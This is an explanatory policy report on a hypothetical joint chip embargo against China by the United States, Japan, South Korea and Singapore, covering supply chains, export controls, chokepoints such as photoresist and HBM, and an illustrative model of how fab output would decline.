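# A planned chip embargo on China by the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore

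## What is a preplanned chip embargo?

A preplanned chip embargo is an agreement among governments to stop supplying a country with semiconductors, and the means of making them, if that country takes a specified action. The governments settle the details in advance. In the hypothetical embargo considered here, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore would act against China, most likely in response to a Taiwan contingency, meaning a crisis in which China uses force or a blockade against Taiwan. The embargo would cover chips, chip designs, and the machines and materials that chip factories use. The United States and Japan already restrict some of these exports, and members of the US Congress want to restrict more, but no government has published an agreement to impose a joint embargo later.

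### How an AI chip gets made

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. The H200, from the American company Nvidia, is a convenient example because US officials decide case by case whether Chinese customers may buy it.

Nvidia's engineers lay out the H200's roughly 80 billion transistors with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which also checks the design for faults before manufacturing. Nvidia has no chip factory, or fab, of its own, so it sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. The foundry for the H200 is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose fabs make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers.

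Inside the fab, machines build the circuits in layers. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, a third projects a pattern of light onto the coating, and others etch away the unwanted material. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times. The light step, lithography, largely determines how small the circuits can be. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and newer ones extreme ultraviolet (EUV). The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey of export-control law from a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies. ASML in turn depends on other firms. It draws on more than 100,000 components, often from sole suppliers, as Pottinger notes in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*. (Matthew Pottinger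 was US deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration.)

The industry calls each generation of manufacturing process a node and names it in nanometres, such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. A smaller number means a newer generation, though the figure no longer measures any particular part of the chip. A leading-generation chip is made with, or designed for, the newest process in volume production. A mature chip is made with an older process, usually 28 nm or above. Mature chips are still heavily used, and Pottinger lists consumer electronics, vehicles, energy storage and the most advanced American weapons among their uses.

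The H200 also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, because a fast processor sits idle if data reaches it slowly. The main makers of HBM are Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States. In the next stage, packaging, a factory mounts the processor and its memory on a common base and connects them. After testing, the part goes into a server, and a data centre connects thousands of these servers. The data centre's owner may train AI models on them or rent out the computing power, so a Chinese company can use H200s located outside China.

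Chip production is spread across many countries. According to *Washington, Taipei, and Beijing*, Schell, Diamond and Ellis's introduction to a study of the chip trade, chip design and its software are largely American, and the most sophisticated manufacturing machines come mainly from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Taiwan and South Korea dominate manufacturing and packaging, while much of the testing happens in China and Southeast Asia. CSIS cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 times or more, and an industry executive told Schell's group that the number may be in the hundreds. Because no country has the whole supply chain at home, China relies on many foreign suppliers, and a government that wants to cut China off needs other governments to do the same.

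### Export controls, embargoes and an embargo held ready

Most of what the press calls "chip bans" are export controls, rules that let a listed good, service or technology leave a country only with a licence. Exporters apply, and officials weigh the item, the buyer and the intended use. How much a control restricts exports depends on how officials treat the applications. In January 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security changed its policy on exports to China of the H200 and equivalent or weaker chips. Exporters still needed a licence, but officials would now review each application case by case instead of starting from a presumption of denial (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

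An embargo is a refusal to supply a whole class of goods, with few or no licences granted. It differs from a licence requirement in degree, since a requirement under which officials refuse nearly every application amounts to an embargo on that item. The US rules of October 2022 came close to this for American equipment going to Chinese fabs that make logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) at 16 nm or below. Those rules largely did not restrict older generations of chips, but a full embargo would also cover much of that ordinary trade.

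Under a preplanned embargo, governments would leave peacetime trade under existing controls and cut supply only if a specified event occurred. A standing embargo takes effect at once and stays in place. Both could cover the same goods, and analysts disagree about which timing is better. Pottinger wants wider restrictions now, while McKinney (2024) warns in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* that each peacetime control reduces the shock an embargo could cause in a war.

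The closest published model is *On Day One* (Bromley and Freymann, 2024), a broader economic plan. It proposes that Congress authorise a response to a Taiwan crisis in advance and leave it "on the shelf", because leaders will have no time to develop ideas from scratch once a crisis starts and will choose among plans that already exist. However, the plan mostly concerns ordinary trade, which the United States would wind down over years through tariffs or quotas, and it advises against asking other countries to cut their own trade with China. On chips, it says only that Washington would probably tighten its controls in every plausible scenario. Legislation for a chip embargo could also be prepared in peacetime, but a joint refusal to supply has four parts and would need much more than legislation.

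The governments need to agree on a list of items that covers machines, spare parts, repair services, chemicals, EDA software and chip designs as well as finished chips. The list has to match from country to country, since a Chinese buyer refused in one will try the next. The governments also need to settle practical details in advance, such as what happens to goods already on a ship when the embargo starts. When the United States tightened its rules in November 2026, it allowed 30 days for qualifying shipments en route, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

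The four governments also need a trigger, the event that sets off the embargo. An invasion would be easy to recognise. A partial blockade, or a "quarantine" in which Chinese coast guard ships stop and inspect cargo vessels, would be more open to dispute. Bromley and Freymann think that if Taiwan gave in to pressure without fighting, there might be no consensus even in Washington for drastic economic measures. The embargo would need that consensus among all four governments. An automatic trigger would avoid the delay of reaching agreement, but each government would have to give up its own decision on a very costly act.

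A preplanned embargo also includes legal orders that are ready to sign. The United States can act quickly. The Commerce Department filed its November 2026 rule on the 16th, and it took effect on the 19th. U.S. allies mostly base their control lists on international arrangements, which work far more slowly. According to CSIS, adding an item to the list of the largest, the Wassenaar Arrangement, can take up to three years. Russia is also a voting member. Allies could avoid that wait by drafting orders under national law beforehand.

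The last part is a set of conditions for lifting the embargo. If China doesn't know what would restore its chip supply, the embargo gives it no reason to stop what it is doing. An older deterrence proposal, *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), suggested that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chipmaking machinery if China invaded. McKinney considers the permanence of the damage to be that threat's strength. An embargo is reversible, so the four governments could offer to end it in return for a withdrawal, but Chinese leaders could also hope to wait it out.

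### US controls up to December 2026

The United States first restricted sales to individual Chinese companies, the telecoms firms ZTE and Huawei. The first Trump administration used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei. This rule covers goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration imposed controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China as a whole. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers slightly slower chips that were nearly as good for training AI, and a year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to many more chips and machines. In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls and 140 names to the Entity List, the US list of organisations that may receive controlled goods only under licence. The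 AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, followed in January 2025, but four months later the second Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

In December 2026, US officials still consider H200 sales to China case by case. However, a rule of 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre worldwide that the exporter knows will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster explain. The rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Congress may go further. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200,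 for at least 18 months. In July, Beijing had already condemned the plan to put such measures in the defence bill, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group and dated 2 December, describes two courses for the administration, a bargain with China or strict enforcement, and rates a muddle between them as the most likely outcome. All of these measures, in force or proposed, apply in peacetime and do not depend on a Taiwan crisis.

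### Why these four countries

Taiwan would normally come first on any list of embargo partners, because its foundries make more than 90 percent of the world's leading-edge logic chips. In a conflict over Taiwan, those foundries might stop production because fighting damaged them, a blockade cut off their supplies, or someone disabled them on purpose. McKinney cites a May 2024 Bloomberg report that ASML can shut down its EUV machines remotely. The chips China could still buy would then depend on suppliers elsewhere.

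South Korea matters most among those countries. It ranks second to Taiwan in the most advanced chips, according to the Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon*, and The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* raises the objection that China could turn to Samsung under any plan that relies on the loss of TSMC. Japan's strength is in chipmaking machines, while the United States has machines, design software and chip designs. Singapore has chip factories, but it also belongs in the group because it is a trading hub and so a possible route for diversion, the movement of a controlled good to a forbidden user through a third party or country. The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries because of this risk, so Washington would be asking for help from a country whose chip imports it now restricts.

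A group made up of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore is plausible, but analysts usually name different groups. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, points to Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Pottinger would start with the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, then build a larger circle that includes South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and India, but does not mention Singapore. Bromley and Freymann give Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia as examples of core allies.

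The four countries therefore don't include two important suppliers, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Taiwan's absence matters less, because its exports to China would probably stop anyway in the crisis that sets off the embargo. The absence of the Netherlands is more serious. China has no EUV machines, but its fabs use ASML's DUV machines, which need parts and servicing. The Dutch government has controlled some of ASML's exports since 2023 and has tightened those controls several times, but it objects to orders from Washington. The MATCH Act, a bill that Congress is negotiating to add to the defence package, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their controls with American ones, after which the United States would restrict their equipment makers itself. "We will not simply be told what to do," the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November, as Stan (2026)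 reports in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*. A four-country embargo would need either a separate Dutch decision to join or the kind of American pressure that Sjoerdsma was rejecting.

As of December 2026 there is no publicly known agreement among the four governments, or any similar group, to impose a chip embargo if a specified event occurs. The closest is a reported deal between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking equipment, but it covers controls that already apply. The public evidence on American planning suggests that little has been prepared in secret. In December 2023 the House of Representatives' select committee on China, after an exercise that simulated a Taiwan crisis, concluded that the United States had no contingency plan for the economic effects of a conflict. Freymann (2025), in *The Missing Pillar*, quotes the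 committee's finding that no office had primary responsibility for planning the response with allies. Those findings are three years old, and governments may have made secret plans since. A secret plan would speed up an embargo once a crisis began, but it could not deter China's leaders unless they knew about it.

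## What do the four countries supply to China's chip industry?

An embargo by the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore would do the most damage where Chinese companies have no supplier outside those countries. The largest trade is in chipmaking equipment. China imported a record $51.1 billion of it in 2025, according to *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026), an analysis of Chinese customs data by Silverado, a Washington think tank. Japan and the Netherlands shipped the most, followed by Singapore and the United States.

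Those figures understate the American role, because customs data record the country a machine left, not the company that made it. Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that direct imports from the United States fell by more than a third in 2025 to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017. (Silverado puts the American share at 9 percent, which implies more than twice that sum, so the two analyses probably count different goods.) Yet the three largest American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years. They have expanded production in Singapore and Malaysia, and the machines they build there enter China as Southeast Asian goods.

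By two estimates, foreign companies sold China roughly two-thirds or more of its new chipmaking equipment in 2025. The market research firm Yole Group estimates in *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* that Chinese suppliers held 23.2 percent of their home market that year, up from 8 percent in 2021. The China Semiconductor Industry Association puts their 2025 share at 35 percent, according to van Gerven's *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (2026). Beijing reportedly now approves fab expansions only if at least half of the new equipment is Chinese. Yole expects the domestic share to reach 39 percent in 2030, which would still leave most of the market to foreign suppliers.

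### United States

American companies lead the world market for machines used in two of the basic steps of chipmaking. In 2024 they had 61 percent of the market for machines that deposit thin films and 59 percent for dry etching machines. CSET, a technology research centre at Georgetown University, calculated these shares from companies' worldwide revenue, so they don't measure how much China depends on American machines. Chinese firms already supply about 40 percent of etching and thin-film deposition equipment in China, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

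Most of that progress is probably in machines for older chips. AMEC, one of China's two leading makers of etching machines, had more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines by the end of June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). But its 14 nm etching machines were still in trials at SMIC, China's largest foundry, while its rival NAURA was mass-producing machines for 28 nm (TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026)). Chinese companies are much further behind in atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time and is needed for the most advanced chips. They had less than 1 percent of the world market for this equipment in 2024. They also still depend on foreign vendors for high-end inspection machines, KLA's speciality,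 though Yole sees steady progress.

In 2023, CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* estimated that China, working alone, would probably need decades to replace the advanced American machines that Washington restricted in 2022, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. That may now be too pessimistic about China's own toolmakers. Japanese help would still make a difference, because Japan is the second-largest supplier of both etching and deposition machines.

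Chinese toolmakers also import many of their parts. In an interview with Nikkei Asia, former CIA analyst Alex Rubin compared them to the makers of China's C919 airliner, who assemble it in China from American and European parts. Kevin Kurland, a former US Commerce Department official, told Nikkei Asia that European and Japanese firms can replace many of the parts that blacklisted Chinese toolmakers no longer get from the United States. An embargo that covered components would therefore slow the production of Chinese substitutes too, but European parts would remain available.

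China depends on Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, an American business with a German parent, for chip design software. Chinese suppliers include Empyrean and Primarius, according to a 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Copies of the foreign software already in China would stop working when their licences ended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) places software keys, including those that renew existing licences, under the same controls as the software they unlock. There is no reliable public estimate of how long China would take to fully replace the foreign software.

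China depends on American companies most for the most powerful AI chips. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, projected that Chinese companies would supply half of the country's AI chips in 2026. Beijing discourages purchases of American chips, but it approved orders for Nvidia's H200 by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance that reportedly could exceed 400,000 chips. The House committee describes the best domestic alternative, Huawei's Ascend 910C, as roughly equal to Nvidia's H100, the model before the H200.

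### Japan

Japan is China's largest foreign source of chipmaking machines. It supplied $14.3 billion worth in 2024, or 30.4 percent of China's imports of such machines, according to TrendForce's *China’s 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025). In the year to March 2026, the combined China sales of Japan's five largest toolmakers fell for the first time, to ¥1.47 trillion ($9.1 billion). Sales by the three that make machines for building circuits on wafers dropped by nearly 20 percent, while Advantest, which makes testing equipment, sold about 20 percent more.

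Photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, gives Japan more leverage than most of its machines do. Japanese companies hold more than 70 percent of the world photoresist market, according to TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025). Fabs use ArF resist, a type made for 193 nm light, to produce chips from about 65 nm down to 7 nm. Chinese producers supply around 20 percent of the country's needs for the simplest types of resist but less than 1 percent for ArF, according to Tom's Hardware's *China developing critical chipmaking supply chains*. High-end resist also spoils within three to six months, so a fab can't stockpile enough to last for years.

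The Chinese government wants domestic firms to meet 40 percent of the country's photoresist needs in 2026, up from around 10 percent in 2024. China could get much of the way to that target with simpler resists and still import nearly all its ArF. Xuzhou B&C Chemical, one of the companies working on ArF materials, aims for mass production by about 2031, according to TrendForce's *China Pushes Advanced Photoresist as Xuzhou B&C Targets KrF and ArF* (2026). Sources at several Chinese chipmakers were more upbeat, telling Ma (2026) of "significant progress" in *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency*, an article in the state-owned China Daily. However, laboratory progress can take years to become steady supply, because a fab has to test each new resist with its own process before relying on it.

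Japan is not known to have fully cut off supplies. Rumours of a cut-off spread in late 2025, but Tokyo had announced no ban, and industry sources suggested that the producer Shin-Etsu had run short of capacity and limited deliveries to smaller fabs.

Japan also dominates the market for machines that coat wafers with resist and develop the pattern afterwards. Tokyo Electron has 100 percent of the market for the versions used with EUV lithography, according to an older analysis by SemiAnalysis. China's fabs have no EUV machines at present, so Tokyo Electron's coaters for DUV lines matter more to them, though a Chinese company, Kingsemi, sells an alternative. Shin-Etsu and Sumco of Japan are the largest producers of silicon wafers, but China could also buy from Siltronic in Germany, GlobalWafers in Taiwan and its own growing wafer industry.

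Japan's Nikon and Canon and the Netherlands' ASML are the only companies that make commercially viable lithography machines. In 2024, Japan had 17 percent of the market and the Netherlands had 79 percent. The four-country embargo would include Japan but not the Netherlands, so China would lose the smaller supplier and keep the larger one. If the Netherlands stopped selling instead and Japan didn't, Nikon could fill part of the gap.

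### South Korea

South Korea's strongest position is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). All three main producers are South Korean or American, so the four countries control the supply without help from others. China's main memory maker, CXMT, has not reached mass production of HBM, and the House committee concludes that China has virtually no domestic source. Washington already restricts HBM exports to China, including memory made in South Korea, so a South Korean order on HBM would mostly add a second government's enforcement to an existing control.

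Ordinary memory for phones and computers is easier to replace. CXMT and YMTC already make it in China, and both have begun their largest expansions yet in response to a worldwide shortage. A sudden loss of Korean memory during that shortage would still hurt Chinese electronics companies, even though a domestic product exists. (Samsung and SK hynix also own memory fabs inside China, which makes the Korean decision harder.)

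US rules still allow a Chinese designer without Washington's approval to order some 14 or 16 nm chips from an allied foundry such as Samsung's, if the chips have fewer than 30 billion transistors. An embargo could stop those orders. SMIC could in principle make many of these chips, but it would have to fit them onto production lines that Chinese customers already want to use.

Korean chipmaking machines and parts give Seoul less leverage. South Korean fabs buy only about 20 percent of their equipment from domestic firms, and Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026) describes Chinese machines as a growing threat to Korean ones. South Korean companies also make parts that wear out inside etching chambers, such as silicon rings. Losing these would inconvenience Chinese fabs, but Japanese and Chinese firms make similar parts.

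### Singapore

China imported $5.7 billion of chipmaking equipment from Singapore in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before. Much of it came from American companies, since Applied Materials and KLA both manufacture in Singapore. Under an embargo, Singapore would stop those shipments, as well as re-exports of machines and chips made elsewhere.

The chips that Singapore produces itself are less important to China. GlobalFoundries and Taiwan's UMC make mature chips there, and Micron makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. China now has about half of the world's capacity for mature chips, according to CSIS, and the Chinese company YMTC makes flash memory. Without Singapore's chips, some Chinese manufacturers would have to redesign products around different ones, but few would be unable to find a replacement.

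| Item | Main suppliers in the group | China's dependence | Best Chinese alternative | Outlook for replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etching and deposition machines | United States, Japan | About 60% foreign | AMEC, NAURA, Piotech | Well under way at 28 nm; slow for the newest chips |
| High-end inspection machines | United States | Nearly all foreign | Skyverse | Steady but incomplete |
| Design software | United States | High | Empyrean, Primarius | No firm date |
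| AI chips | United States | About half of the market | Huawei Ascend | Available, but weaker than the best imports |
| ArF photoresist | Japan | Over 99% foreign | Xuzhou B&C, in development | Company target of about 2031 |
| Coating and developing machines | Japan | High | Kingsemi | No firm date |
| Silicon wafers | Japan, South Korea | Moderate | National Silicon Industry Group | Under way, with other foreign suppliers |
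| Immersion lithography | Japan (Nikon) | Nearly all foreign, mostly Dutch | SMEE 28 nm machine, in trials | The slowest of the machine types |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | Nearly all foreign | CXMT | Not yet in mass production |
| Ordinary memory | South Korea, United States, Singapore | Moderate | CXMT, YMTC | Already in production |
| Mature chips | Singapore | Low | SMIC, Hua Hong | Already in production |

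### When a large share is a chokepoint

A chokepoint is an input that the buyer needs and can't replace in time. A version of the MATCH Act proposed in Congress in June 2026 (Baumgartner 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*) would define a chokepoint machine or component, regardless of market share, as one that no "country of concern" makes in high volume with capabilities comparable to those of American and allied products.

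Polishing machines flatten the wafer dozens of times during production. American companies had 60 percent of the world market in 2024, but Chinese firms' share rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, nearly all of it through one company, Hwatsing. SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC and CXMT already use its machines, according to Hwatsing's annual report. If American companies stopped supplying them, Chinese fabs could order more from Hwatsing, though they might lose some performance on the most advanced lines, where substitutes are less proven.

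If the embargo cut off ArF photoresist, a Chinese fab would have only a few months to find a replacement, with almost no domestic product to order. American companies such as DuPont could not replace the Japanese suppliers, because the embargo would apply to them too. Photoresist is therefore a chokepoint the four countries control, although the MATCH Act would not list it because the bill covers machines and components, not chemicals.

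The bill's test also treats all allies as a single supplier. A four-country embargo needs a second condition, that no country outside the group can supply the product instead. HBM meets both conditions. Immersion lithography meets only the first. It puts a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns with DUV light. The most advanced Chinese immersion machine, from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), is still in trials at 28 nm, but the Dutch company ASML could go on selling its machines to China.

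### What China could still buy outside the group

ASML ships 90 percent of the world's immersion machines, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). Chinese customers accounted for 70 percent of ASML's sales of these machines in 2024, and the paper estimates that they received about 90 of them. Sales to China have since slowed, and the country's share of ASML's total sales fell to 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The Dutch government bans EUV exports to China and requires licences for the more advanced immersion machines, but Chinese fabs use older models to make 7 nm chips by exposing the same layer several times.

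If the Netherlands stayed out, ASML could also keep servicing the machines already in China, which need specialised maintenance about every six months. A ban on servicing would not stop every machine when its next maintenance was due, because Chinese fabs have other sources of parts and expertise. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that they were upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand parts and independent engineers. A second Dutch company, ASM, specialises in atomic layer deposition, where Chinese firms have hardly any market share. Dutch neutrality would therefore leave China with a foreign supplier in two of its weakest areas, lithography and atomic layer deposition.

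Germany's main role is as a supplier to ASML, whose machines contain Zeiss optics and Trumpf lasers. German companies could also keep selling wafers and chemicals directly to China. Malaysia is another route outside the group. It shipped $3.4 billion of chipmaking equipment to China in 2025, although American toolmakers account for a large part of that trade.

Washington could stop many of these sales without the other governments' consent. In December 2024 it extended the foreign direct product rule to certain chip machines, including those containing chips that could not have been made without American technology. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* exempts 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, from some of the resulting licence requirements. South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan and Malaysia are not exempt. American law therefore covers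 machines from South Korea and Singapore, the group's two smaller equipment suppliers, more fully than those from Japan, so an embargo would depend heavily on Japan's own export controls.

Taiwan, the other large supplier outside the group, already falls under US rules on advanced chips, and its government said in 2022 or early 2023 that it would support their enforcement. The rules have not always worked. TSMC made nearly three million components for the Chinese designer Sophgo, which passed them to Huawei for its AI processors.

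US officials could extend their controls to the Netherlands by ending its exemption. ASML would find these controls hard to avoid because its Californian subsidiary, Cymer, supplies the light sources in its machines. The June version of the MATCH Act would go further, letting the US control foreign machines with any amount of controlled American content. It would also require a licence to service machines in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to appeal to Congress directly, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

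Even with legal authority, Washington would need more time than a crisis would allow. The June text gives the allies 240 days rather than 150, and allows another 60 despite the stated risk that China would use the delay to stockpile machines.

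## How would an embargo reduce what China's factories can make?

An embargo by the four countries would gradually reduce Chinese chip production over months and years. Fabs would run short of some chemicals first. Their machines would then break down more often, more of their chips would be faulty, and companies would struggle to equip new production lines. The damage would be much worse for 7 nm chips than for mature chips, because Chinese suppliers can replace more of what older processes need.

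### What would run short, and when

Chinese fabs don't publish their stocks, so the times given here are rough estimates.

Fabs would first run short of consumables such as photoresist, gases, cleaning chemicals and blank wafers, which they buy constantly. High-end resist spoils so quickly that even a fab that filled its stores just before the embargo would have little usable ArF resist left after six months. A fab with low stocks might notice a shortage within weeks. Blank wafers and many gases keep longer, and China could buy more from its own companies or from Germany. Managers could stretch the resist by running fewer test wafers and dropping their least important products. If the resist ran out, the fab could neither start new wafers nor finish those already in production. An advanced wafer spends roughly three months in the fab, so a plant that starts 50,000 wafers a month has about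 150,000 unfinished at any time.

Foreign servicing and deliveries of spare parts would end on the first day, but China's chipmaking machines would keep running for a while. TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) explains that they need regular calibration, software updates and replacements for worn parts. Lithography machines are due for maintenance about twice a year, so the effect would probably start to show after six months and grow over the next two years. Fabs can stockpile the parts that wear out most often, but they are less likely to have the right spare for a rare failure. TrendForce doubts that independent repairers can fully replace the manufacturers, who control the software and the precision components. A fab that lacks a part can take it from another machine, which keeps most of its equipment working but leaves it with fewer machines.

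Chinese fabs seem to depend on foreign engineers to keep some of their machines running. American companies stopped supporting China's advanced fabs after the October 2022 controls, but SMIC's advanced production still grew. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to Congress, former US official McGuire (2025) attributes this growth to allied companies, which kept staff on site at SMIC and Huawei facilities. He thinks China probably could not keep its DUV lithography machines running without ASML's help. McGuire was arguing for a ban on such servicing, so he had a reason to stress its importance, but ASML's accounts give him some support. Maintaining and upgrading installed machines brought in €2.8 billion of its €9.3 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and customers would be unlikely to pay so much for work they could easily do themselves.

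A four-country embargo would send home the Japanese engineers but not the Dutch ones. It could still disrupt ASML's machines in China, because their light sources need replacement parts from Cymer in California, and the other large producer of light sources, Gigaphoton, is Japanese. ASML's engineers could therefore remain in China but be unable to get the parts they needed.

Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, would start to fall within a few months. Machines drift out of calibration, and a substitute chemical that nearly matches the original can still cause defects. With fewer inspection machines, a fault can affect thousands of wafers before anyone notices it. The worst losses would probably come between six months and two years into the embargo. After that, yields could partly recover as engineers learned to work with the substitutes. Stocks of the original materials would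 delay the fall and give engineers more time to test substitutes.

An embargo would affect new production lines for longest. Suppliers would cancel machine deliveries at once, but that wouldn't reduce existing output. The loss would appear over the following year or more, as planned lines failed to open. Stockpiled machines could greatly reduce this loss. China got about 90 immersion lithography machines from ASML in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, and McGuire believes it is building up a reserve. But a production line needs every type of machine in the right proportion, so spare lithography machines are little use without the Japanese machines that coat the wafers.

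### A simple model of a fab

These effects multiply one another. A basic model of a fab's monthly output is:

**working chips = capacity of the scarcest tool group × uptime × yield × chips per wafer**

A tool group is all the machines in a fab that do one kind of step, such as etching or inspection. Its capacity is the number of wafers it could process in a month if the machines never stopped. Every wafer must pass through every group, so the group with the lowest capacity limits the whole fab. Uptime is the share of time the machines run.

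An invented fab can process 50,000 wafers a month and makes large processors, 60 to a wafer. Before the embargo, lithography is its scarcest tool group and half of its chips work. All the figures below, including the rates of decline, are illustrative.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcest tool group, wafers a month | 50,000 | 50,000 | 45,000 | 40,000 |
| Uptime | 90% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
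| Yield | 50% | 48% | 44% | 40% |
| Chips per wafer | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Working chips a month | 1,350,000 | 1,224,000 | 927,000 | 691,000 |
| Change from before | | −9% | −31% | −49% |

In the first year, stocks of parts and materials protect the fab from most of the shock. In the second year, engineers start taking some inspection machines apart to repair others. Inspection machines then become the scarcest equipment, so extra scanners would no longer raise output. By the third year, capacity, uptime and yield have each fallen by a fifth, which together cuts production almost in half.

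Suppose the owner had also planned to add 10,000 wafers a month of capacity each year. Without an embargo, the fab would have reached 80,000 wafers and 2.16 million working chips a month by year three. It loses 810,000 of those chips a month because the expansion is cancelled, and 659,000 because its existing lines decay. In a growing industry, an embargo may therefore reduce output more by preventing expansion than by wearing down existing lines.

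The results depend heavily on how well the fab can replace what it loses. In a mature fab with good Chinese substitutes, capacity might fall from 50,000 to 48,000 wafers, uptime from 90 to 86 percent and yield from 90 to 88 percent. Output would be 10 percent lower after three years. At the other extreme, a fab that used up its resist after six months and found no replacement would make nothing from the seventh month on, however good its machines were.

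The model also leaves out some ways to adapt. For example, designers can make a chip smaller so that more fit on each wafer and a smaller share contain a defect, but a smaller chip also does less work. *Innovation under Pressure* (Triolo, 2026) describes Huawei weighing this tradeoff for one of its AI processors.

### Making advanced chips without EUV

Lithography machines are the hardest fab machines for China to replace. ASML's immersion machines can't print lines narrower than about 38 nm in a single exposure, and 7 nm chips need finer lines. SMIC makes these with multiple patterning. It either splits one layer's pattern across several exposures, or prints the pattern once and uses repeated deposition and etching to turn each line into two or four.

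Each extra round takes machine time and materials and adds another chance to misalign the pattern. An advanced fab therefore needs more etching, deposition and inspection per wafer than a mature fab, so a shortage of any of the three would affect it sooner.

SMIC has pushed this method a long way. Its newest process, called N+3, makes the Kirin 9030 processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone. *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* (Li and Yang, 2026), written after a teardown of the phone, describes N+3 as SMIC's third-generation 7 nm-class process, though some reports in December 2025 called it a 5 nm process. In places, its wires are closer together than those of Intel's much newer 18A process. Despite this dense wiring, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the processor remains significantly less efficient than its foreign rivals.

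All of this relies on ASML's scanners, so it matters whether China can build its own. In early 2026, SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company. Triolo says it is probably meant for 28 nm chips, though SMIC may later try to push it to 7 nm as it did with ASML's machines. By July, Chinese companies had started producing immersion machines for limited commercial use, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026).

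That is real progress, but on a tiny scale. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the Chinese target is five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. At that rate, China would need 18 years to build as many immersion machines as it bought from ASML in 2024.

China's EUV programme is further from helping its factories. A Huawei-led group has reportedly built a prototype that generates EUV light but has not made working chips with it. In October 2026 Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China is developing the technology (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). A week later a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source; ASML's production machines use 250 watts or more. With so little light, each exposure takes much longer, so a machine using it could process only a few wafers an hour. The start-up's source is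 three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026).

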